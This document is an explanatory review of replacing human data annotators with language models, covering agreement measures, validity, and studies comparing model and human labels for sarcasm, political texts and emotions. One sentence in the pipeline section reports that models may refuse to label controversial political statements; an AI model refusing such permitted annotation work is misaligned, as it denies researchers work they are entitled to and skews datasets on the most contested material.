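# Language-model data as a substitute for human annotation: missing human intuition and dataset validity

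## What human annotation provides and what makes a dataset valid

Data annotation means attaching information to raw material, such as sentences, images or recorded conversations, so that a person or a computer program can use it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train and test their systems on annotated data. Social scientists annotate speeches, news articles and online posts to count what is in them. For a long time, researchers, students, hired experts and crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) did this work by hand. Since about 2023, large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have done a growing share of it. They now also write material that people used to write, including whole conversations.

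Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) divide annotation into three kinds in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, a study based on 132 publications and ten interviews. The kinds are labelling (such as identifying the plant species in a photograph), evaluation (such as choosing the better of two chatbot answers) and production (such as writing a caption for a video). They treat all three as measurement. A team defines a concept, writes instructions for detecting it (which annotators call a codebook), applies them to each item, and should then check the results.

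### What an annotator does

Sarcasm is a good example because the words alone seldom show whether a remark is sarcastic. In *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, Jang and Frassinelli (2024) asked 60 English speakers to imagine being a close friend of a man named Steve and to type replies to 32 situations. In one, Steve gives you a watering can for your birthday with a strange smile, though you own no plants. One reply was "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." The participants then rated their own replies from 1 (not at all sarcastic) to 6 (completely sarcastic), and six other people rated each reply on the same scale.

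No word in the watering-can reply expresses annoyance. A rater who finds it sarcastic has to notice that the present is useless without plants, that people usually give thanks for presents, and that hardly anyone plans to shower under a watering can. A codebook could not list all such facts in advance. *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020), a review of research on detecting sentiment in text, says sarcasm is hard to recognise because of factors such as common ground, the knowledge that speaker and listener share.

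Even the question "is this sarcastic?" turns out to be two questions. *iSarcasm* (2019) separates the sarcasm a writer intends from the sarcasm a reader perceives, since readers from another background may miss it or see it where the writer meant none. The difference matters in practice. Jang and Frassinelli cite earlier work in which detection models trained on readers' labels fell from an F-score of 0.75 to 0.33 when researchers tested them on writers' labels. (The F-score combines how many sarcastic items a model finds with how many of its finds are correct; 1 is perfect.)

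### Labelling real text and writing new text

A language model can replace people at two points. One is annotation, where an LLM annotator receives a text that a person wrote, along with instructions, and returns the label. *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an annotator model that maps inputs to annotations, from which another system, the task learner, learns. The annotations may include confidence scores, reasons and comments as well as categories.

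The model can also write the text itself, whether the reply to Steve or both sides of a long conversation. Tan and colleagues list many projects that build dialogue datasets this way because it is cheap. Anyone can dispute a model's label by rereading the real reply, but if the model also wrote the reply, there is no human utterance to check. Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024), in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*, point out that researchers normally judge synthetic data by its utility for a task and its fidelity to some real dataset. Language models are trained to predict the next piece of text, not to reproduce a particular dataset, so researchers have to demonstrate fidelity rather than assume it.

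Papers in leading social science journals use language models to label data much more often than to simulate people. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, found 27 papers that used prompted models to measure social concepts, with 50 measurement tasks in total. The model labelled data in 47 of these tasks and simulated survey respondents in the other three. They counted only quantitative measurements, which probably leaves out a good deal of generated text.

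### Shared signal and variation

People who collect human labels may want the reading that annotators share, with individual mistakes averaged out, or a record of how annotators differ. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first aim prescriptive and the second descriptive. For example, a social media company that enforces a hate speech policy needs labels that apply the policy consistently, while a researcher who studies what people find hateful needs annotators' own opinions.

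Their experiment shows how much the instructions determine which of these a team gets. Sixty annotators, in three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Those who gave their personal feeling agreed 73.9% of the time on average, compared with 93.7% for those who applied detailed guidelines. A control group received the same question as the guideline group but only a short definition of hate speech, and agreed 72.5% of the time. Asking for an impersonal verdict therefore did little to raise agreement without detailed criteria.

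Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the distinction into a statistical model. In its basic form,

observed label = true label + item difficulty + annotator tendency + momentary noise.

An annotator's errors can come from a stable tendency, as when someone who knows no medicine calls a true claim about vitamin D false every time she sees it, or from noise, as when a tired annotator gets an easy question about Venus right in one session and wrong in the next. Adding annotators helps with both, provided their tendencies do not all lean the same way, but it does not help with an item that misleads everybody. This assumes that each item has one true label. Chew and colleagues also allow the true label to differ from person to person, as it plausibly does for hate speech, and in that case averaging the labels discards part of what the team set out to measure.

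Averaging ratings into a single label discards the disagreement between raters. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), which describes a competition for systems that learn from disagreement, includes an item from the Steve dataset in which Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four raters gave it 1, 3, 1 and 2. The label distribution is 50% for 1, 25% for 2 and 25% for 3, and a single label of 1 would hide that half the raters chose a higher score. The competition had one task for predicting the distribution and another for predicting each rater's score. A system can do well on the first and badly on the second if it gets the proportions right but assigns the scores to the wrong raters.

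Not every disagreement is worth keeping. Harvey and colleagues name five sources of trouble in annotation:

- error: the annotator did not follow the instructions;
- ambiguity: the instructions do not settle the case;
- impossibility: the item itself contains too little information;
- subjectivity: the answer depends on the annotator's values or beliefs;
- identity: the annotator is not the kind of person whose judgement the team wanted.

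When model data replaces human annotation, who made the judgment matters most. If the task is to record which answer people prefer, a model's preference is the wrong kind of data, whichever answer the model picks.

Genuine variation in judgement also seems to be common in the data used to train chatbots. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between AI answers, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of items and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely errors. Major public datasets of this type still keep only one label per item, either because only one person judged it or because the dataset's makers merged the judgements.

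### Reliability and Krippendorff's alpha

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) defines reliability as the extent to which a procedure gives the same result on repeated trials. Researchers can check it by having the same annotator label the same items again later, but very few do. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report such a check, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research. The usual evidence of reliability is agreement between different annotators.

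Raw agreement misleads because some of it comes about by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement).

Observed disagreement is how often two annotators differ on the same item. Expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and a negative value means that annotators differ more than they would by chance. *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (2022) explains that the measure also works with missing labels and with ordered scales, where a rating of 1 against 2 can count as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 6.

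When a label is rare, alpha can be lower even though raw agreement is higher. If half of all labels are "sarcastic", two labels drawn at random differ half the time, so expected disagreement is 0.50. Annotators who agree on 80% of comparisons have an observed disagreement of 0.20, and alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.60. If only about 8% of labels are "sarcastic", two random labels differ about 15% of the time (2 × 0.08 × 0.92). Annotators who agree on 90% of comparisons have an observed disagreement of 0.10, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.15, or about 0.33.

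The same thing happens with real data. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three coders label 100 texts for each of 14 political science studies. For one concept, commercial issues, the coders agreed 90% of the time, but alpha was 0.37. They warn that with so few positive cases, a single changed label can move alpha a great deal. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement beside alpha, which seems sensible whenever one label dominates.

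No single threshold for Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, suits every dataset. The guide to the *krippendorffsalpha* statistics package (2021) describes values from 0.4 to 0.6 as moderate and values above 0.8 as near-perfect, but adds that the right threshold may depend on context. Agreement about sarcasm tends to be low. For one collection of online debates, *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) reports an alpha of 0.68 for whether one speaker disagreed with another and 0.23 for whether a speaker was sarcastic.

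### Comparing distributions with Jensen–Shannon divergence

Alpha measures how much a group of annotators agree. To compare a model's distribution of answers on an item with people's, researchers need a measure of distance between distributions. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists Jensen–Shannon divergence as one widely used measure. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no labels.

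People might split 60/40 between "sarcastic" and "not sarcastic" on an item that a model labels "sarcastic" every time. The calculation uses the average of the two distributions, which is 80/20.

1. For the people, multiply each share by the logarithm of its ratio to the average share, and add: 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.151.
2. For the model, do the same: 1 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.322.
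3. Take the mean of the two results, which is about 0.24.

This model is perfectly accurate on the item when measured against the majority label, but the divergence of 0.24 reflects the 40% of people whose reading never appears in its output. Some software reports the square root, here about 0.49, so figures from different studies need checking before they are compared. The measure also ignores the order of labels, so it treats a shift from 1 to 2 on the sarcasm scale the same as a shift from 1 to 6. For rating scales, Leonardelli and colleagues instead used the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the ratings are.

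### Validity depends on the use

Both measures compare labels with other labels, but validity depends on whether the labels measure what their makers say they measure, well enough for the intended use. Harvey and colleagues stress that annotators can agree because they all misunderstand the concept in the same way.

A language model can produce nearly identical scores on every run without measuring what a researcher wants to measure. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) had a model score 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainable systems. The same organisations and individuals had answered survey questions on those topics. Over five runs, the model's scores had a reliability coefficient above 0.99, but their correlations with the survey answers ranged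 from 0.03 to 0.18. These low correlations do not prove that the model misread the submissions. The scores may be a fair measure of what organisations say in public but a poor measure of what they report in a questionnaire. Business associations, for instance, voiced more concern in their submissions than in the survey, and a careful human reader of the submissions might also have failed to predict the survey answers.

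A true label can still be invalid. If a dataset is meant to record only attributes stated in the text, and an article names a senator without mentioning a party, a model may still supply the correct party from memory. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) shows that an accuracy check cannot catch this error, because the label matches the facts.

A team cannot ensure validity just by maximising reliability. Nakamura and colleagues observe that counting a keyword is perfectly repeatable but usually misses the concept. Leaving more to annotators' judgement captures the concept but allows them to disagree.

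How much error is tolerable depends on how the labels are used. In training, a system can often learn well despite scattered mistakes, but it will learn to repeat consistent ones. In evaluation, the labels are the answer key, so each wrong label penalises a correct answer. In statistical inference, the pattern of the errors can matter more than their number. Suppose one comment in five is sarcastic in each of two equally large forums, and a model catches all the sarcasm in the first forum but only half in the second. Its labels are right for 95% of comments, yet a researcher who counts them will report that sarcasm is twice as common in the first forum as in the second.

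Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, set different conditions for different uses. If a researcher wants to forecast an outcome from text, such as share prices from headlines, the model must not have been trained on the test texts. If she wants to use the model's labels to estimate a relationship, she needs a small sample labelled by the procedure she would apply to every text if she had unlimited time and money. Without that sample, she cannot know how large the model's errors are or where they occur.

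Evidence of validity comes in several forms. The questions below follow Desai and colleagues, applied to sarcasm labels.

| Aspect of validity | Question | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look plausible? | Read a random sample |
| Content | Do they cover the whole concept? | See whether friendly teasing counts as well as hostile mockery |
| Convergent | Do they match accepted measurements of the same concept? | Compare them with trained annotators' labels |
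| Discriminant | Do they capture a neighbouring concept instead? | Try rude comments that the writers meant literally |
| Predictive | Do they go with outside facts as they should? | See whether readers answered the comments with jokes |
| Hypothesis | Do they give results that theory leads one to expect? | See whether silly behaviour draws more sarcastic replies |

Most published work goes no further than the convergent check. Desai and colleagues found this check in 22 of their 27 papers, usually as a comparison with human labels, which are not error-free themselves. They found no validation for eight of the 50 tasks.

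### A working definition of human intuition

Critics of substitution often say that models lack human intuition, meaning the ability to judge from experience and context without applying a stated rule. This claim is hard to test. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges that synthetic annotations may miss nuances of human labelling in subjective tasks, but adds that this is difficult to verify. Three things can be observed, however. People read implied meaning, as with the watering can. They differ from one another, as they did over "hi". And they show recognisable patterns in how much they say in conversation, what they leave out and how they respond when something goes wrong.

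No study measures intuition as one quantity, and there is little reason to expect the three to correlate. A model could label sarcasm exactly as most readers do and still give the same answer every time on texts where readers disagree.

A gap on any of the three may also come from a vague codebook or a text that lacks the needed context. In 13 of the 27 papers that Desai and colleagues examined, researchers gave the model a word or short phrase for the concept without defining it; in one case they asked only whether a post was offensive. Human annotators given so little guidance may rely on shared training or discuss the task with each other, but nobody can trace where the model's understanding of the word came from. A fair comparison gives people and models the same instructions and context, then improves both and repeats the test. If people already agreed under the vague instructions and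 the model matched them only after someone wrote the rule down, the people had been supplying that rule themselves. If people could not agree either, as in the control group of Röttger and colleagues, the instructions are at least partly at fault.

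## How well language models reproduce human labels

To label texts with a language model, a researcher writes a codebook, turns it into a prompt, runs the model and converts its output into labels. Many researchers repeat this with more runs or other models. Errors can enter at every step, and some have little to do with how well the model interprets the text. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* reports that minor choices, such as how to phrase the prompt or which model to use, shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points on typical tasks in company strategy research.

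### The labelling pipeline

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) follows one example through the whole process. Students tell a simple chatbot their study goals for the week, and an annotator scores how specific each goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. A goal that says which tutorial and adds "by reading all the materials" scores 1, because "materials" is still vague. Naming the five assigned articles raises the score to 2.

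The codebook contains these rules and examples. Without them, an annotator has to guess what "specific" means, and a model may rely on surface features such as how fluent or promotional a text sounds. It might, for instance, give a 2 to a long, well-written plan that commits the student to nothing.

The researcher puts the codebook, the student's words and the permitted labels into a prompt. Changes that a person would hardly notice, such as a rephrased question or a different order of options, can flip a borderline label. Nakamura and colleagues built 64 versions of each prompt by including or leaving out six components, and ran them through seven models. Explicit classification rules helped most, raising agreement with human labels by about three percentage points, while telling the model to reason step by step added less than one point.

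The model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose that only the labels 1 and 2 are plausible for a goal, with scores of 2 and 1 respectively. The model outputs label 1 about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and more than 99% of the time at 0.2. A lower temperature makes the output more repeatable but doesn't change which label is most likely, whether that label is right or wrong. However, Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, warns that companies may change a model without notice, so that the same prompt gives different labels a few months later.

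A program must then extract a label from the output. If the model writes that a goal is "fairly specific, although the materials are not named", the program may record the wrong score. Many researchers therefore ask for a bare label, such as "Yes" or "No". Refusals are harder to handle. Törnberg notes that models trained to avoid controversy may refuse to label some political statements. If the program counts a missing answer as "No", the dataset will be least accurate on the most controversial material.

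Finally, researchers can take the most common label from several runs or several models. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha with individual people was on average 0.07 higher for a majority vote across models than for single models. As with human annotators, voting does not remove a misreading that all the runs or models share. Some models also hardly vary between runs. Over ten runs, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that divided human coders and on 11% of the rest. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 2% and 1%, so a stable label from that model is weak evidence that a text is clear.

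To find out how many errors remain, researchers compare a sample of the model's labels with human ones. They should not use that sample to write or improve the prompt. Otherwise they may fit the prompt to those texts and overestimate how well it will work on the rest.

### ChatGPT and crowd workers

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) drew a lot of attention with an early comparison, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. They gave the same instructions to an early ChatGPT model and to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The texts were 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about content moderation (removing or flagging posts on social media). Some of the rules were subtle. For example, a tweet that Twitter had marked as "disputed" did not count as relevant for that reason alone, because it was an example of moderation rather than a comment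 on it.

Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than crowd workers' on average, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. They measured accuracy as agreement with trained research assistants, using only texts that two assistants had labelled the same way. The study therefore shows that ChatGPT was closer than crowd workers to trained annotators on the clearer texts. It could not show that ChatGPT was better than trained annotators, because their labels were the standard. ChatGPT's accuracy in judging whether a text was relevant ranged from 59% to 83% across four datasets. On the dataset with the lowest accuracy, it often mislabelled tweets about the suspension of particular users, which the researchers attributed to a lack of examples in the prompt.

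Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 97% at 0.2. Two trained annotators agreed 79% of the time, and two crowd workers 56%. The model's figures are hard to compare with the human ones, because running one model twice is more like asking one person twice than asking two people.

### Labels the model could not have memorised

Many early studies tested language models on public datasets. Language models are trained on internet text, which may include those datasets and their labels, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, avoided this problem by repeating 27 annotation tasks from 11 datasets that were behind passwords or came directly from the original researchers. The model's training data may include some of the tweets and speeches, but it is very unlikely to include the labels.

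One study tested GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, on 27 annotation tasks, using prompts based on the original annotators' instructions. For each task, the prompt was revised after a review of the model's mistakes on 250 texts, then tested on 1,000 others. The median accuracy was 85% and the median F-score was 0.71, but F-scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.97. In nine tasks, GPT-4 missed more than half of the true cases, or more than half of the cases it identified were wrong, or both. Even within a single dataset of US Congress speeches, its F-score was 0.81 on one task and 0.26 on another.

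GPT-4 did well on tasks that resembled summarising, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto was about the past, present or future. It did worse when it had to distinguish national, racial and religious identities, or to infer the context of a conversation to tell whether a tweet criticised a scientific paper. This fits the idea that people bring something to the task that models lack, though Pangakis and Wolken were reluctant to generalise about which kinds of task suit a model. Revising the prompts helped only a little. Running the model repeatedly was more useful because it showed which labels were unstable, so a person could concentrate on checking those. About 85% of labels stayed the same over at least five runs, and these were clearly more accurate than the rest.

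Some of GPT-4's apparent errors may have been mistakes in the human labels. As a partial check, Pangakis and Wolken trained BERT, a smaller and older language model, on human labels for each task. With 1,000 training examples, BERT beat GPT-4 on 10 of the 14 tasks with enough labels for the test. The human labels therefore followed patterns that BERT could learn from examples but GPT-4 had not picked up from the instructions. Those patterns may have been the concept the researchers had in mind or just habits the original coders shared.

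GPT-4 was released in 2023, and current models are much stronger, so its failure rate is a poor guide to theirs. The best recent evidence comes from a study that also dropped the assumption that human labels are correct.

### People and models with the same codebook

Nakamura and colleagues asked whether models disagree with people any more than people disagree with each other. The three authors, all PhD students with training in political science, labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. They answered one yes-or-no question per study, such as whether a speech at the United Nations presented climate change as a security threat. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (released in May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (released in April 2026), labelled the same texts using the same codebooks. The authors did not discuss difficult cases or look anything up.

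The studies fall into two groups of seven, according to how well the three people agreed. The table gives average values of Krippendorff's alpha and leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse than the others.

| Tasks | Agreement among people | Agreement between each model and people |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable (alpha above 0.4) | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Less reliable (alpha below 0.4) | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

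On the less reliable tasks, the models agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other. This could happen simply because the models vary less than people do, even if they don't read the texts any better. Suppose each text has two possible readings, and each person independently gives the usual one 80% of the time. Two people will then agree on 68% of texts (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a model that always gives the usual reading will agree with each person on 80%.

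The models also had trouble with the same texts as people. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the third author 89% of the time on average when the other two authors agreed about a text, and 66% when they disagreed. On the less reliable tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

The models disagreed with each other more on texts that people also disagreed about. Nakamura and colleagues measured the models' disagreement with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer "Yes". It is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On the more reliable tasks, it averaged 0.075 when the three people agreed on a text and 0.250 when they did not.

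Some statements were hard to label. A speaker from the Maldives told the United Nations that environmental damage was threatening the country's survival. The codebook listed such statements as borderline but did not say how to label them. In the British Parliament, a speaker praised a colleague's long campaign for local health services, which could be emotive language or ordinary courtesy. Agreement among the three people on emotive language was no better than chance.

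Experts also disagreed more often on the texts where the models disagreed. Five political scientists with doctorates in relevant areas each labelled 20 texts from one of two studies. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, and 60% where the models agreed least.

Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, each of whom labelled 20 texts from one study. Half were texts on which the models had agreed most, and half were texts on which they had agreed least. Average alpha with the three authors was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd workers, and the models were closer to the authors in 11 of the 14 studies. This comparison doesn't assume that any group's labels are correct, and it supports the earlier result from Gilardi and colleagues across a wider range of tasks.

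### What a clearer codebook changed

If vague instructions cause much of the disagreement, better instructions should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on one of the 14 studies. That study classified advice to American leaders during Cold War crises as mainly about an opponent's politics or mainly about military matters, and many documents dealt with both. The revised codebook had clearer definitions, guidance for mixed cases and examples of each type.

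With the longer instructions, alpha among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement with people also rose for most of the recent models, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse.

The three people may have improved partly for other reasons. One had written the new codebook, and all three had labelled the same texts before. Practice cannot explain the models' improvement, since they kept no memory of the first round, or the crowd workers' results, since each worker saw only one version of the codebook, chosen at random. The new codebook made the workers more consistent, lowering the Gini impurity of their labels from 0.42 to 0.29. Their agreement with the authors also rose, from 60% to 66%, but with only 22 workers and 20 texts, that difference could be due to chance.

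*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users push back against their answers, found a similar effect. Six models classified 198 conversations, first with a preliminary set of rules and then with a fully developed codebook. Their agreement with the codebook author's labels rose from 0.68–0.81 to 0.84–0.91, measured by Cohen's kappa, which scores agreement between two annotators and corrects for chance. The models and conversations were the same both times, so the improvement came from the instructions.

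People labeling the Cold War documents agreed very little until someone wrote the rule down, so they were not supplying it by intuition. For this task, at least, the vague codebook explains the disagreement better than missing intuition in the models does.

### Whether human labels deserve precedence

When a model and a person disagree, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text may allow both readings. Comparing the model's labels with human ones cannot by itself show which. Nakamura and colleagues argue that researchers have little reason to prefer the human label automatically, because recent models agree with careful people about as often as those people agree with each other, and the disagreements concentrate on the same texts. Törnberg had similarly advised in 2024 that researchers reviewing disagreements consider whether the model's reading is better.

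Nakamura and colleagues recommend that researchers label a small random sample by hand, improve the codebook, and then use disagreement among models to find more texts for people to review. They also propose a way to calculate a range of results that allows for texts no codebook can settle. The random sample is important because models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, which disagreement among them would not reveal.

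The evidence for treating model and human labels equally is weaker on tasks where the labels are less reliable. An alpha of 0.28 is too low for most research purposes, whether people or a model produced the labels, so a model that reaches the same level has only matched a poor measurement.

The samples were also small. If a model agrees with a person on 80 of 100 texts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 72% to 88%. The study could therefore miss a fairly large gap on a single task, and an average over seven tasks can hide poor performance on one of them. Showing that a model can safely replace people requires a test designed for that purpose, not just a failure to find a clear difference.

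All 14 tasks had only two possible answers, but models have also done well with more categories. Nakamura and colleagues repeated their comparison with detailed codebooks from three other projects, one of which sorts reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached alphas of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while the three authors averaged 0.46. The original labels are older than the models, so memorization may explain some of the models' agreement with them. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) sorted software engineering papers into 22 categories of problem. Two people had a kappa of 0.62 with each other, and the model's kappa with them ranged from 0.64 to 0.80.

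The human coders' lack of training is a more serious limitation. Research teams usually practise together and discuss difficult cases before they start coding. Nakamura and colleagues left this out because it would have given the coders information that the models did not have, but they acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more.

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) trained three people through three rounds of practice and discussion, then had them and five models apply a codebook with 72 codes to 2,560 messages from an AI service for teachers. A message could receive several codes, so the researchers measured agreement by dividing the number of codes that both annotators chose by the number that at least one chose. Agreement averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between models and people. Researchers would normally conclude from this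 gap that the models were worse.

Liu and colleagues then asked an education researcher who had not taken part in the coding to compare pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. When comparing a person's codes with a model's, the expert preferred the person's 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference well within chance. For several codes, the expert rejected an interpretation that the human coders shared and preferred the models'. The coders may have picked up shared habits in their practice sessions that were not in the codebook and were not always improvements. However, these results rest on one expert's judgement, and two of the paper's seven authors work for an education AI company.

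Pangakis and Wolken's results also suggest that ambiguity explains only part of the disagreement. GPT-4 did badly on tasks where the original coders had agreed little, but above that level its performance was almost unrelated to how well the coders agreed. If ambiguity caused most of the disagreement, GPT-4 should have kept improving as human agreement rose. One reason it did not may be the model's age. Another may be that the coders shared an understanding of the task that the written instructions left out, which would also explain why BERT could learn from their labels what GPT-4 had missed.

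The ban on looking things up also limits the conclusion. It made the comparison fair, but people had to judge short passages with little more than the codebook. In ordinary research, a coder who is unsure about a Cold War memo can read the surrounding documents or ask a historian. If she then disagrees with the model, there is good reason to prefer her label, at least until someone reruns the model with the same documents.

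## Judgements that depend on intuition: implicit meaning, emotion and tone

Every task in the comparison by Nakamura and colleagues came with a codebook. People also make many judgements for which nobody has written a usable rule, such as whether a comment is bitter or what a question implies. If models lack human intuition, they should do worst on these.

### Emotions with and without telltale words

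Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, looked for this pattern across the 28 labels in GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 English Reddit comments. Three to five people had labelled each comment with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". The researchers used 2,000 of these comments: 500 on which all annotators chose the same emotion, 1,000 with partial agreement, and 500 on which no two annotators shared a label.

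Four models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B) each labelled every comment 40 times, ten times at each of four temperatures. Together with a second dataset of the same size, this produced 640,000 responses. For each comment, the researchers compared the share of responses that named an emotion with the share of people who chose it.

The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between models and people ranged from 0.45 for Qwen to 0.59 for Claude Haiku. It was 0.30 for RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model further trained (fine-tuned) on GoEmotions labels. Disagreement among the annotators cannot explain the whole gap, because on comments where they all agreed, the divergence was 0.10 for RoBERTa and 0.31 to 0.56 for the other models.

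Part of the gap may come from how many labels the models gave, since they were prompted to select all that applied. If every annotator chose gratitude alone and a model always returned both gratitude and joy, the model's distribution would be 50/50 and the divergence would be 0.31, even though the model had found the right emotion. The differences Inoshita and colleagues report for the 28 labels imply that Qwen gave about 1.1 labels per comment and the other three models about 1.6 to 2.0, while the human shares for each comment add up to 1. Qwen also had the lowest divergence.

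RoBERTa's score may also be inflated, since the study does not report excluding RoBERTa's training data from the 2,000 comments. The other four models are all small, and they received the names of the emotions but no definitions or examples. Larger models or fuller instructions might do better.

The differences between emotions are more relevant to intuition. The correlation between the models' shares and people's ranged from 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, but from 0.06 to 0.18 for realization (1 would mean that they ranked the comments identically, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated). Grateful people often write "thanks", but someone who writes "so that's why my bread never rises" expresses realization without using a word for it.

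To test this idea, Inoshita and colleagues gave each emotion a lexical transparency score with two parts:

- embedding similarity: how close the name of the emotion is to the texts that people gave that label, when a program represents both as lists of numbers that reflect meaning;
- lexicon coverage: the share of those texts that contain at least one word listed for the emotion in the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a dictionary that links English words to emotions.

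The transparency score is the average of its parts, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Across the 28 labels, the correlation between transparency and human–model agreement was 0.51. The average human–model correlation was 0.47 for the five most transparent labels (love, gratitude, remorse, joy and sadness) and 0.19 for the five least transparent (neutral, realization, approval, relief and disapproval).

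This supports the idea that models do worse when readers have to infer an emotion, but a correlation of 0.51 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Nervousness was not among the five least transparent labels, yet it had some of the lowest human–model correlations. Embedding similarity alone had a correlation of 0.42 with agreement. Lexicon coverage had a correlation of 0.28, which could be due to chance. The lexicon groups words under eight basic emotions, so it may be a poor guide to 28 labels. People may also disagree more about what counts as realization than about what counts as gratitude. With only a few annotators per comment, such disagreement would lower the correlation for any annotator, human or model.

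The second dataset, EmoBank, has English sentences that people rated from 1 to 5 for valence (how pleasant), arousal (how exciting) and dominance (how much in control). The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.49 to 0.67 for valence but only 0.19 to 0.34 for arousal and dominance. Qwen had the smallest average error because it kept its ratings close to the middle of the scale. Such ratings are seldom far wrong, even when they fail to distinguish cheerful sentences from sad ones.

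Inoshita and colleagues also tried calibration, which uses a sample of human labels to correct a model's output. The most effective method was isotonic regression, which learns to convert the model's share for each emotion into the human share, with the constraint that a higher model share never gives a lower human share. It reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three of the models, to about 0.5, and slightly increased it for Qwen. Calibration of this kind can correct a consistent bias, such as those three models' overuse of "disapproval", but it cannot identify which comments a model mislabelled.

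The researchers advise against using a model without human checks for any emotion where its correlation with human annotators is below 0.3. By that standard, GPT-5.4-mini could label 12 of the 28 categories unaided.

### Implied meaning when the context is supplied

A reader may misjudge a Reddit comment shown without the conversation around it. Each test item in *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) has a question, a situation that supplies the context, and five possible meanings. When a timid guest asks a host sitting beside an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?", the best answer is "Please close the window". In another situation, the same words could be an offer to turn on the heater.

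GPT-4o wrote the situations and meanings, and Arai and Ren kept the 819 items on which at least four out of five people chose the same meaning. On 400 hard items, people chose the consensus answer 88% of the time. OpenAI's o3, the best of 12 models, scored 67%, and GPT-5 scored 62%. The selection exaggerates the gap because the hard items included many on which models had disagreed with people, and the consensus rule had already removed items that divided people. Models probably come closer to people on ordinary questions.

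In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help. Models that answered wrongly typically chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself", which reads an insult into the question. Requiring GPT-5 to write an explanation before answering raised its score by only one percentage point.

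When models have to list implications, they tend to infer too little. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) had two models extract stated and implied information from texts, then asked crowd workers to judge the results. The workers accepted most of what the models had found but added a good deal more. In socially rich texts, models were more cautious than people about drawing inferences, while in short factual texts people became more cautious. Models can infer too much or too little, depending on the task.

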